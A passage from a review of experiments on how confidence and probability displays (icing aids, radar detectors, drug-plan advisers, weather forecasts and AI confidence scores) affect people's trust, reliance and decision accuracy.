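These results fit McGuirl and Sarter's argument that an overall accuracy figure is not enough to judge advice in a particular case. Suppose the aid is 95% likely to be right on half of the approaches and 45% likely on the other half, which averages 70%. Given the stall rates from the earlier experiment, a pilot who always follows it would stall on about 39% of approaches, as before. A pilot who follows it only on the 95% approaches, and otherwise flies as if there were no aid, would stall on about 26%.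 The aid would then be better than none, provided that pilots can completely ignore doubtful advice.

Pilots in the updated group were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Knowing the aid's confidence should help with this decision too, because a failed response is evidence against the diagnosis, but how far the pilot should then doubt it depends on how likely it was to begin with. Suppose the correct response fails to bring quick relief 20% of the time and the wrong one fails to do so 90% of the time. If the aid was 95% likely to be right, it is still 81% likely to be right after a first failure, so the pilot should persist. If it was 45% likely to be right, it is now only 15% likely, and the pilot should reverse at once. A pilot who knows only the 70% average would estimate 34% in both cases and would reverse some responses that were about to work.

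The experiment leaves some doubt about what produced the benefit, because the trend display showed both the current confidence and its history, and pilots may have used either. Both groups had an aid, so the comparison cannot show whether the updated group did better than pilots with no aid.

It is also unclear how much attention the display took up. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden. Price objects that if everyone misses every failure, the test cannot detect a difference in burden between the groups.

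*Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection System* describes a test of ICEPro, a later icing aid that shows pilots the limits within which an iced aircraft can fly safely. Twenty-nine pilots flew the same approach with simulated ice, and those who had ICEPro's cues got into fewer hazardous upsets. With these limits, pilots can see what to avoid without having to judge how far to believe a diagnosis.

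### A target detector with a confidence score

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) tested confidence scores on a task with less to do at once. Forty-one students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether an enemy target was present. After each image disappeared, an aid either gave no advice or reported a possible target with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, shown as a number on a coloured bar. The students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

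The scores were well calibrated: there was a target in 75% of the images with 75% confidence, and so on. With the clearer images, participants' answers followed the scores closely:

| Aid's confidence | Participants reported a target | False alarms when there was none | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 70% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 62% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 70% |

The accuracy column follows from the other figures and the number of targets. Without advice, the false alarm rate was 36%.

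Spain and Bliss conclude that participants calibrated their compliance to the aid's confidence, but they treat the rise in false alarms as a drawback and compare it to automation bias. The accuracy figures suggest instead that participants gave the score too little weight when it was most informative, even though the share of targets they reported matched it well. Someone who ignored the images and answered "target" at 75% confidence and "no target" at 25% would have been right on 75% of those trials. Participants also had the images but were right on only 70%. The images did give them some information, since they were right 62% of the time when the score was no help.

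Participants also responded to the aid's reputation. Spain and Bliss told some of them that the aid was an advanced expert system and others that it was obsolete. With poor images and 75% confidence, the first group reported a target 85% of the time and the second group 74%. At 25% confidence the label made no significant difference. The same confidence number can therefore influence people more when they think the system is good, at least when they can't see much for themselves.

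This experiment shows that people respond to the aid's confidence score. It doesn't show that they do better with the score than with the same advice alone, because it had no condition in which the aid gave advice without a score.

### Drug plans and a group with no display

Price ran two experiments to find out which format works best and whether any format is better than not showing confidence at all. The first measured how much attention each format takes. Twenty-nine students identified confidence levels of 25%, 50% and 75% as quickly as they could, first as their only task and then while playing a block-matching game similar to Tetris. The formats were a plain number, a bar, a pie chart, a colour, a labelled category and a cartoon face that ranged from sad to happy. All except the plain number appeared both with and without the percentage.

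Without the game, participants took 1.03 seconds to read a bar with a number and 1.52 seconds to read a colour. During the game, they took 1.60 seconds to read a pie chart with a number, compared with 1.98 for the pie chart alone, 1.90 for the face and 2.01 for a category with a number. Adding a number to the pie chart made it quicker to read under load, even though it put more on the screen. The face was no quicker to read than the charts, although Price had expected people to process emotional expressions automatically.

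No format was best on every measure. During the game, participants were more accurate with a colour and a number together than with a bar, a face or a colour alone. The experiment timed people only on recognising one of three levels. A pilot must also decide how to respond, which may take much longer.

In the second experiment, 100 people aged 18 to 27 chose prescription drug plans from a table of 15. They typically had to find the plan with the most coverage, a premium under a certain amount and the lowest deductible. An aid suggested a plan, and participants had 45 seconds to agree, disagree or look at some alternatives first. They then rated their trust and found out whether their answer was right. Each person saw one of four confidence displays (a number, a pie chart with a number, a category with a number, or a face) or no display.

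Participants completed 30 trials in which the displayed confidence was well calibrated and 30 in which it was meaningless because the aid was right 67% of the time whatever confidence it displayed. The display format had no significant effect on trust ratings, reliance, accuracy or speed, and participants with no display did about as well as the others.

Price scored reliance from 1, for rejecting the suggestion at once, to 4, for accepting it at once. On the trials with well-calibrated confidence, the averages were:

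| How often the aid was right | With a confidence display | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.10 | 2.19 |
| 50% | 2.62 | 2.49 |
| 75% | 3.15 | 2.94 |

People without a display relied less on the aid when it was less reliable, although nothing on the screen marked those trials. Price attributes this to their checking the suggested plan against the table. If the plan failed one of the criteria, they knew it was wrong without needing a confidence score.

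With a display, trust ratings rose from 3.71 out of 7 at 25% confidence to 4.68 at 75%. Without one, they did not differ significantly between the three confidence levels. The display may have changed how much people trusted each suggestion without changing what they did with it. But the group without a display had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on either measure.

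Price also concludes that the meaningless confidence scores misled people, who trusted the aid less at 25% confidence than at 50% or 75%, although it was equally accurate at all three. This is doubtful because people who never saw the scores showed a similar pattern. Their reliance scores on the same three sets of trials were 2.78, 3.54 and 2.99, compared with 2.65, 3.38 and 3.13 for people with the display. The trials themselves probably differed in some way, such as how hard the suggestions were to check.

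### Why the results differ

Price points out that earlier studies had no control group without a confidence display. That is a fair criticism of Spain and Bliss, but it applies less to McGuirl and Sarter, whose fixed group had no case-by-case confidence. The fixed group did know the aid's overall reliability, while Price told participants only that their aid was mostly reliable. Knowing the overall reliability should have made the fixed group harder to outperform, so the difference in comparison groups is unlikely to explain why McGuirl and Sarter found a benefit and Price did not.

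A better explanation is how easily people could check the advice. Price's participants had everything they needed in the table. The pilots could not see the tail, and could test a diagnosis only by acting on it and feeling whether the aircraft recovered. A confidence score is most useful when it provides information people can't quickly get themselves.

The tasks also differ in how easily a person who doubts a suggestion can find an alternative. A pilot who knows there is ice but doubts that it is on the tail has one obvious alternative, the wing. Someone who doubts one drug plan has 14 others to consider and little time. Price's participants often failed to find the right plan even when they knew that a suggestion was wrong. With a well-calibrated display, they chose correctly on only 59% of the trials at 25% confidence.

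Expertise matters for the same reason. Instructor pilots know how to recover from a stall and can rely on their own reading of the aircraft. Only nine of Price's 100 participants had ever bought drug insurance, but this probably made little difference because the answer was in the table. Spain and Bliss's students, who were also novices, responded strongly to the confidence scores but did not combine them well with what they had seen. This suggests that expertise may help people benefit from a score more than it helps them notice it.

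Feedback is a weaker explanation. Price's participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they could have worked out the aid's average reliability. But the group with no display could not have used this feedback to tell which suggestion to doubt next. Spain and Bliss also gave feedback after every decision, and their participants still followed the scores.

The experiments also can't show whether the stakes explain the difference, because none of them varied the stakes. A stall is more likely to kill someone than a poor drug plan is, but nobody was in danger in any of these experiments, and Spain and Bliss's students responded to confidence scores even though they received only course credit. Instructor pilots may still take a simulated stall more seriously than students take a simulated insurance choice.

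Even when advice is hard to check, a display helps only if its probabilities are accurate and people act on them. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (2020) tested a tool that shows the probability of hazardous weather along a flight path. The most accurate version reduced the squared error of people's probability judgements by 41% compared with no tool, while a version closer to current forecasts reduced it by 7%. In a study with drones, Okamura and Yamada found that people kept relying on an automatic inspection system after its reliability indicator had dropped sharply (*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, 2020).

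Researchers could adapt Price's task to test whether the confidence display's benefit depends on people being unable to check the suggestion. The table of plans could disappear after a few seconds, as Spain and Bliss's images did, so that people would have to decide how far to trust a suggestion they could no longer verify. If the confidence display helped then, but not when the table stayed in view, that would explain much of the conflict with the icing experiment.

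## Weather forecasts with and without probabilities

Unlike Price's participants, who could check each drug plan against a table, people cannot check a forecast of tonight's low temperature in advance. If probabilities are most useful when people cannot verify a prediction themselves, they should help with weather forecasts. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues have tested this in experiments where people decide whether to pay for protection against ice or snow. Some participants see a single-value forecast, such as a low of 35°F, and others also see the probability of freezing.

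### The cost-loss rule

In one of the group's main tasks, participants run a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. The group adapted the task from one that Roulston, Bolton and colleagues used in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. Salting the roads costs $1,000 a night. Leaving them unsalted costs nothing if the temperature stays above 32°F, but brings a $6,000 penalty if it doesn't.

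Suppose the probability of freezing is p, protection costs C and the loss without it is L. Leaving the roads unsalted costs p × L on average, so salting is cheaper when:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Here the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or 16.7%. Since the forecasts used whole percentages, the best policy is to salt at 17% or above. At 20%, not salting the roads costs $1,200 on average, $200 more than salting. At 45%, it costs $2,700, or $1,700 more.

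This rule lets researchers judge a decision separately from luck. A manager who doesn't salt at 40% has made a mistake even if the night turns out mild. But the rule assumes that only the average cost over many nights matters. If a single penalty would bankrupt a company, it should salt at lower probabilities.

### Four kinds of forecast

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) compared different forecasts in this task. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiment in detail. Each of the 304 student participants, whose average age was 19.5, made decisions for 120 winter nights.

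All participants saw a forecast low temperature. The first group saw nothing else, the second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and the third saw that chance as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 days like this. The fourth group also saw a computer system's advice on whether to salt. The system applied the 17% rule, but participants did not know the threshold.

Each night, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the forecast to help them make an informed decision. They then chose whether to salt and saw the actual temperature. On half the nights, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F. On the other half, LeClerc kept the forecast temperatures the same but doubled the spread of the actual ones, so the average error was 6.5°F.

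The table shows the results for the 150 people who had the more accurate forecasts first. The avoidable loss is how much more their decisions cost per night, in expected terms, than the best policy:

| Forecast shown | Average trust (1–5) | Avoidable loss, smaller errors | Avoidable loss, larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 2.14 | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | 2.21 | $127 | $459 |
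| Temperature and percentage | 2.58 | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and frequency | 2.82 | $89 | $320 |

Both probability formats significantly raised trust and improved decisions compared with the temperature alone, and the difference between the two formats was not significant. Over both halves, percentages cut the avoidable loss by about a third.

But in every group, the average participant did worse than if they had ignored the forecasts and salted every night. With the larger errors, every night had at least a 26% chance of freezing, so salting every time was the best policy. With the smaller errors, salting every night would have cost only $76 a night more than the best policy.

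LeClerc attributes this to people's tendency to gamble rather than accept a sure loss. The payment scheme may also have contributed. Participants earned $1 for every $1,000 by which their final balance exceeded what they would have had by salting every night, so that strategy earned them nothing. Anyone already below that amount had nothing more to lose by gambling.

Percentages even made people more likely to leave roads unsalted by mistake when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%. People who saw the chance as a percentage did so 65% of the time, compared with 51% for people who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance may look too small to act on. Participants who later described using a percentage threshold put it at about 31% on average, and only two of the 155 people with probabilities mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. These mistakes cost little, though,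 and people with probabilities made up for them by salting less when the risk was low and more when it was high.

According to *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), earlier research suggests that people take fewer risks when a display combines numerical uncertainty with a verbal statement of confidence. This caution could help at 20% but lead to unnecessary salting at 10%.

People who see forecasts without probabilities still know that the forecasts are uncertain. The most common temperature threshold that participants described was 34°F, two degrees above freezing. *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (2025) likewise observes that people add a margin to a single-value forecast, even subconsciously. According to the proposal, adding a margin doesn't work when the possible outcomes fall into two separate groups, such as when some forecasts predict a thunderstorm outbreak and the rest predict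 none.

### Trust when forecasts get worse

Larger forecast errors led to worse decisions in every group, but the decline was smaller with probabilities. LeClerc compared a set of nights on which salting was the right choice in both halves. People with probabilities salted on 64% of these nights when the errors were small and 72% when they were large, while people without probabilities went from 63% to 58%. People with probabilities could see that a forecast of 34°F now carried a higher risk of freezing. The others saw the same temperatures and could learn this only from forecasts that turned out wrong.

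Trust also fell when the errors grew. People who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more than people who didn't, both before and after the forecasts got worse, but LeClerc found no significant evidence that their trust fell any less. LeClerc nevertheless describes uncertainty estimates as a sort of insulation against distrust, which is a stronger claim than the ratings support.

Even this was true only for people who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 who started with the larger errors, probabilities made no significant difference to trust or decisions. When these people later saw the more accurate forecasts, they rated their trust at 2.36 on average, compared with 2.86 among people who saw the same forecasts first. This fits earlier findings, cited by Marusich and colleagues, that trust can lag well behind a change in the system.

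### Why a probability might protect trust

Suppose the forecast is 35°F and the temperature falls to 30°F. Someone who saw only the 35°F would think the forecast was wrong, but someone who also saw a 20% chance of freezing would have had reason to expect freezing temperatures on one in five such nights. LeClerc suggests that misses therefore seem less serious when a forecast includes a probability. A probability may also seem more realistic to people who already know that forecasts are uncertain, and it lets them make decisions based on their own tolerance for risk.

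If probabilities raise trust by making misses seem less serious, the effect should depend on people seeing the outcomes. LeClerc tested this in a separate experiment on drought by telling only some participants what happened after each decision. This feedback did not affect trust, with or without probabilities. But probabilities did not raise trust in the drought experiment, so it was a weak test of why they do so elsewhere.

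The wording of the trust question could also explain some of the difference. Participants rated how far they trusted the forecast to help them make an informed decision. A forecast with a probability contains more useful information, so it deserves a higher rating on that question even if people find the temperature no more believable. In later work on forecasts, Gulacsik and Qin (2022) define trust as the degree to which information appears reliable, adequate or complete. This definition is closer to a judgement of information quality than to Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude towards an agent.

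Probabilities can also protect trust in a forecaster who does not deserve it, because no single outcome can contradict a probability between 0% and 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of freezing on 20 nights when the true chance is 35%. On average, seven of those nights will freeze instead of four. But even if the true chance were 20%, seven or more would freeze about 9% of the time, so users could not be sure that the forecasts were wrong.

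### Advice and false alarms

People in the advice group could have made the best choice every night by doing what the computer recommended. But they followed it for an average of three nights before abandoning it, and did not do significantly better than people who saw only the temperature. Over the 60 nights with smaller errors, the computer recommended salting 42 times, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those nights, so participants probably thought the advice was wasting their money.

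Explaining the advice was no substitute for showing uncertainty in either of two cost-loss games. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc showed some participants the arithmetic behind the 17% rule and told others why following it improves results in the long run. Neither explanation significantly raised trust or improved the expected value of decisions. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a similar result from another game, in which explaining how risk estimates led to a recommendation did little to replace showing the estimates.

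In a third experiment, with 178 students, LeClerc added probabilities to the advice. Students made significantly better decisions with this advice than with the temperature alone. The frequency format also raised trust, but the percentage format did not significantly change it. Percentages therefore seem to affect trust less dependably than they affect decisions.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the number of false alarms directly. They recruited 388 students and analysed the decisions of 354, who each played 60 nights. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best policy was to salt when the chance of freezing was 20% or higher. The computer recommended salting at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Some participants also saw the percentage each night, and a separate group saw only the temperature.

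The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. Trust ratings ran from 1 to 6, and the costs are the expected costs per night of participants' decisions:

| Computer's threshold | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, with percentage | Cost, advice only | Cost, with percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
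| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

People who saw only the temperature gave an average trust rating of 2.37 and had a cost of $1,084. The best policy would have cost $920. Three of the groups that saw percentages did better than salting every night, but by less than $10.

Trust generally rose as false alarms became rarer, and including percentages raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes the researchers saying that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. But even in the group with the fewest false alarms, they made up more than half of the recommendations to salt, so the experiment can't show how people treat an aid whose warnings are usually right.

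Adding a percentage probability to the advice from the computer with the 20% threshold significantly improved decisions and made people follow the advice more. Raising the threshold to 30% to reduce false alarms had no significant effect on either. The percentage raised trust by 0.41 points (p = 0.09) and the higher threshold raised it by 0.27, but neither increase was statistically significant. This comparison doesn't establish that adding uncertainty information preserves trust better than reducing false alarms does, although Gulacsik and Qin cite the experiment as evidence for that claim.

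Trust ratings also did not predict reliance. Among people who saw percentages, those with the 40% threshold reported the highest trust, but their decisions matched the advice no more often than if they had never seen it. Departing from the advice was sensible because the computer advised against salting on 11 of the 18 nights when the temperature fell to freezing. The trust question was about the forecasts, so people may have trusted the percentages and used them to overrule the advice.

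### Adding a third option

Salting is a yes-or-no choice, but many real decisions have more options. *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds* (Han, 2022) tested whether probabilities still help when an extra option adds to the cognitive load. The 191 participants, recruited online and aged 37 on average, advised schools on how to respond to 61 snow forecasts. About half could recommend only closing or staying open. The others could also recommend a one-hour delay, which increased the possible combinations of decision and outcome from four to nine.

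Participants lost 2 points for closing and 8 for staying open if at least six inches of snow fell, so the threshold for closing was a 25% chance of that much snow (2 ÷ 8). Han chose the penalties for a delay so that this threshold stayed the same. Participants with three options also had to consider the chance of at least one inch, because a delay was usually best when that chance was above 50% and the chance of at least six inches was below 25%. Within each condition, about half of the participants saw only the forecast snow depth, and the others also saw the relevant probabilities.

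On average, people who saw probabilities lost 7.2 points more than the best policy would have, while people who didn't see them lost 11.9 points more. This advantage did not differ significantly between people with two options and people with three. People with three options took longer over each decision than people with two (4.6 seconds compared with 3.5) and made more errors. This suggests that their cognitive load was higher, although they didn't rate the task as more challenging. Probabilities did not significantly slow people down. People who saw them found the task slightly harder at first, but not by the end.

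The result is encouraging, but the load was mild because participants had no time limit and could see the forecast while they decided. Han acknowledges that adding a third option may not have been enough to strain working memory. With about 45 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate reduction in the benefit. It cannot show whether load affected trust, because the software did not store the trust ratings properly. Later experiments on water pipes tested memory load more directly by having participants remember digits while reading uncertainty graphs.

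### Other users and less reliable forecasts

Most of the evidence comes from psychology students, but the benefits do not seem limited to them. Han's participants were older, and Han cites earlier studies in which people with no more than a high school education also made better use of forecasts with probabilities. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* describes two experiments comparing the standard warning, which marks an area on a map, with five formats that also showed how likely a tornado was. The probabilities improved understanding of the risk and increased trust. However, PreventionWeb reports that colour-coding led to several misunderstandings.

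It is less clear how far the results apply to professionals. LeClerc notes that real road managers have to consider much more than temperature, including whether rain or snow will fall. They also face more serious consequences than losing a bonus of less than $10.

More recently, Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, varied the reliability of snowfall predictions in two school-closure experiments, with 208 and 163 participants. The predictions were either 70% or 90% reliable, and some participants also saw the raw data behind them. People trusted the more reliable predictions more and followed them more often, but still tended to follow them less than they should have. The raw data seemed to help most when the predictions were less reliable. Trust was high overall, whereas in LeClerc's first road-salting experiment even the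 most trusting group averaged below the midpoint of the scale.

Short's definition of reliability may account for some of this difference, because it counts a prediction as wrong only if it leads to the wrong decision. If schools should close at six inches of snow, a forecast of three inches when five fall is not an error, but a forecast of four when six fall is. LeClerc's participants saw how far off the temperature forecast was every night, even when the miss did not affect whether they should have salted.

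The probabilities in the road-salting and school-closure experiments were also accurate by design. LeClerc drew each night's temperature from the distribution that the forecast implied, and Han adjusted the probabilities slightly to match how often heavy snow fell. Outside the laboratory, accuracy depends on the forecasting model. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, found that people did better as the aid's probabilities became more accurate, much as in the test of the RSAT flight-weather tool. Even the least accurate version of the aid matched what current weather models can achieve, so the experiment does not show what happens when stated confidence is badly wrong. Researchers have tested that with AI confidence scores.

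## Confidence scores that are right and wrong

One of the first experiments on AI confidence scores used accurate ones. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each person, such as age and occupation, and how many out of ten people with each attribute earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they made 40 predictions for a small bonus. Each time, they gave their own answer first, then chose between it and a model's.

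Half the participants saw a confidence score, phrased as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the model's real accuracy. They drew an equal number of cases from each of five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so uncertain cases came up more often than they normally would.

When people saw the model's confidence scores, they switched to its answer much more often if the confidence was above 80%, whereas without scores they switched about equally often whatever the confidence. The scores had this effect even on participants who had to hand a case over without seeing the model's prediction. But they did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers.

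### Why good scores may not improve decisions

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of model confidence. The gap was smaller when the model's confidence was low, and participants found those cases difficult too.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that at one confidence level the model is right on a share m of cases and the person on a share h. There are two possible answers, and the person switches to the model's answer in a fraction s of their disagreements, without being able to tell which ones to pick. Then:

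gain in accuracy = s × (m − h)

If the model is right 55% of the time at low confidence and the person 53%, it hardly matters whether the person always or never switches to the model's answer. At high confidence, the model might be right 95% of the time and the person 85%. If a score makes the person switch in 60% of disagreements instead of 40%, accuracy at that level rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Averaged over all five confidence levels, the gain is 0.4 points, which an experiment with 72 people has almost no chance of detecting.

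Confidence scores help a person and a model together outperform the model alone only if the person is better where the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this advantage by hiding marital status, the most informative attribute, from the model and telling some participants it was hidden. But this lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary cases only from 84% to 83%, so the participants' extra knowledge gave them little advantage. The extra knowledge also made no significant difference to how often they switched to the model's prediction.

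*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) considers people's confidence in their own answers as well as the aid's confidence. It proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, perfect alignment between the two makes the best decision policy more efficient to learn.

### Logic puzzles with high, medium and low confidence

Many AI systems state more or less confidence than their accuracy justifies. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people by giving 184 participants 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. They also rated how useful the advice was, and their own confidence before and after seeing it.

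The researchers simulated the AI system and chose its advice in advance. The advice was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% of them alone. On eight puzzles the confidence label matched the advice, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. The labels were reversed on seven puzzles and showed medium confidence on the other five.

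Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the label matched and by 2 points when it did not. Fregosi and colleagues also measured two biases, each as a ratio of odds:

automation bias = odds(right at first, aid wrong, wrong at the end) ÷ odds(right at first, aid wrong, right at the end)

conservatism bias = odds(wrong at first, aid right, wrong at the end) ÷ odds(wrong at first, aid right, right at the end)

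The odds of an outcome with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). In the earlier example of 100 cases, user A gave up 9 right answers when the aid was wrong and kept 6. The odds of these outcomes are 0.09 ÷ 0.91 = 0.099 and 0.06 ÷ 0.94 = 0.064, and their ratio, 1.55, is A's automation bias. A also kept 7 wrong answers that the aid could have corrected and changed 28, which gives a conservatism bias of 0.19 by the same calculation. A perfect user would score 0 on both measures, and a score of 1 means the bad outcome is as common as the good one. Both measures use the same cases as RSR and RAIR.

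| Puzzles | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Usefulness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matched | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Label did not match | 0.25 | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High confidence | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.27 | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Participants who had answered correctly gave up their answer after wrong advice about one time in eight when the advice had low confidence and one time in three when it had high confidence. Participants who had answered incorrectly failed to benefit from correct advice more than four-fifths of the time when it had low confidence and about a third of the time when it had high confidence.

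Fregosi and colleagues conclude that miscalibration amplifies both biases, but the table contains less independent evidence than it seems. Automation bias concerns only wrong advice, and wrong advice had a mismatched label exactly when its confidence was high. The two figures of 0.46 therefore describe the same answers, as do the two figures of 0.14. Conservatism bias concerns only right advice, and its figures match in the same way, apart from small differences that probably come from calculating the odds over different sets of puzzles. Both results reflect the same finding, that people follow confident advice more, whether or not it is right.

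### Limits of the puzzle experiment

Fregosi and colleagues call the matched labels calibrated, but the researchers judge each case by whether the advice was right. An aid that is well calibrated in the usual sense will still be wrong on one in five of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, and every such error would count as miscalibrated in the puzzle experiment. An aid would count as calibrated in every case only if its confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what people gain when a label reveals whether the advice is right than to what they would gain from a realistic well-calibrated score.

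Everyone in the experiment also saw the same mix of right and wrong labels, rather than a consistently good or bad aid. The high and low labels were right 8 times out of 15, barely better than a coin toss. People might learn to follow the labels more closely if they were dependable, or to ignore them if they were misleading.

All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same label on each. The puzzles with matched labels may have differed from the others in difficulty, or in how easily people could recognise a right answer. The reported margin of error for the 20-point gain is only two or three points, but it reflects the large number of answers, not the small number of puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest randomising the order in future, though swapping the labels between puzzles would help more.

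The experiment cannot show whether the labels helped overall, because it had no group that saw advice without labels. The average gain across the 15 puzzles with high or low labels was about 12 points. Based on the pilot's figures, someone who followed all the advice would have gained about 24 points over the 20 puzzles. Participants might have come closer to that if they had seen no confidence labels.

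The appropriate reliance scores of 0.47 and 0.25 also depend on more than reliance. When the advice is wrong, participants get credit only if their final answer is right, so someone who sensibly rejects the advice but can't solve the puzzle gets none. When a participant and the aid agree from the start, the score depends on whether the participant's confidence then moves in the right direction.

Participants rated advice with matched labels slightly more useful, by 0.12 points on a four-point scale, which Fregosi and colleagues take as a sign that participants could sense the mismatches. But participants also rated high-confidence advice 0.61 points above low-confidence advice, so a slightly larger share of high-confidence labels among the matched puzzles could have produced the 0.12-point difference.

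### Whether people notice miscalibration

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants used an AI aid to help them decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The aid was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about the aid, and then judged 30 more.

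In the first experiment participants had no feedback, and only 29% of those with the underconfident aid and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. Most thought that its confidence was appropriate. In the second, the researchers told participants at the start whether the aid was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of people with a miscalibrated aid then described it correctly, but their decisions hardly improved:

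| Aid's average confidence | Told and given feedback | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | No | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | No | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 8.0 points |

People who knew the aid was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although its accuracy was the same. The best response would have been to subtract ten points from each score. They seem instead to have concluded that an aid whose confidence scores are too high is also bad at the task.

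The wording of the warning may have encouraged this. As an example of overconfidence, Li and colleagues described an aid that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the actual one, so participants who took the example literally would have discounted the scores too much. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback.

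People judging these photographs alone were right 65% of the time, so a gain of 12 points would have taken those with the well-calibrated aid to about 77%, above the aid's 70%. Someone who recognises a street in Chicago may know something the aid doesn't, whereas people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had little to add to their aid's predictions. Again, no group saw the advice without scores, so the effect of the scores is unknown.

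With enough feedback, people can learn to adjust for miscalibrated confidence scores without being warned about them. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an aid had correctly identified the most common colour of dot. The colours were equally common, so the aid's confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after each judgement whether they had been right. Their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten with standard scores, from 55% to 87% with overconfident scores, and from 62% to 88% with underconfident scores.

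In a fourth group, the aid was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. Accuracy in this group rose only from 42% to 69%. By the later trials, 44% of participants had still not learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers model this learning with two quantities. If c is the stated confidence and v is the accuracy that the person expects, then:

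log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the score. The fitted starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a typical newcomer expected the aid to be right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence, and 89% of the time when it stated 90%. After each outcome, b and w shift in proportion to how surprising it was, and w shifts more when the stated confidence was extreme. With a learning rate of 0.18 for both, a single error at 90% confidence would cut the newcomer's expected accuracy at that level from 89% to about 76%.

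The experiment made learning unusually easy. Feedback was immediate, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly. A doctor or financial adviser may wait months to find out whether a prediction was right, so Li and colleagues' first experiment, which gave no feedback, is probably closer to such work.

Overstated confidence can be useful. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that people were sometimes more accurate when an aid appeared more confident than it was. This is probably because people often take too little advice, as in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, and exaggeration offsets their reluctance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions after the researchers adjusted a calibrated model's scores using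 prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities when they make choices. But overstated confidence hurt Li and colleagues' participants, so any benefit depends on how reluctant people already are to take advice. Users who discover the exaggeration may also lose trust in the predictions.

### Numbers and traffic lights

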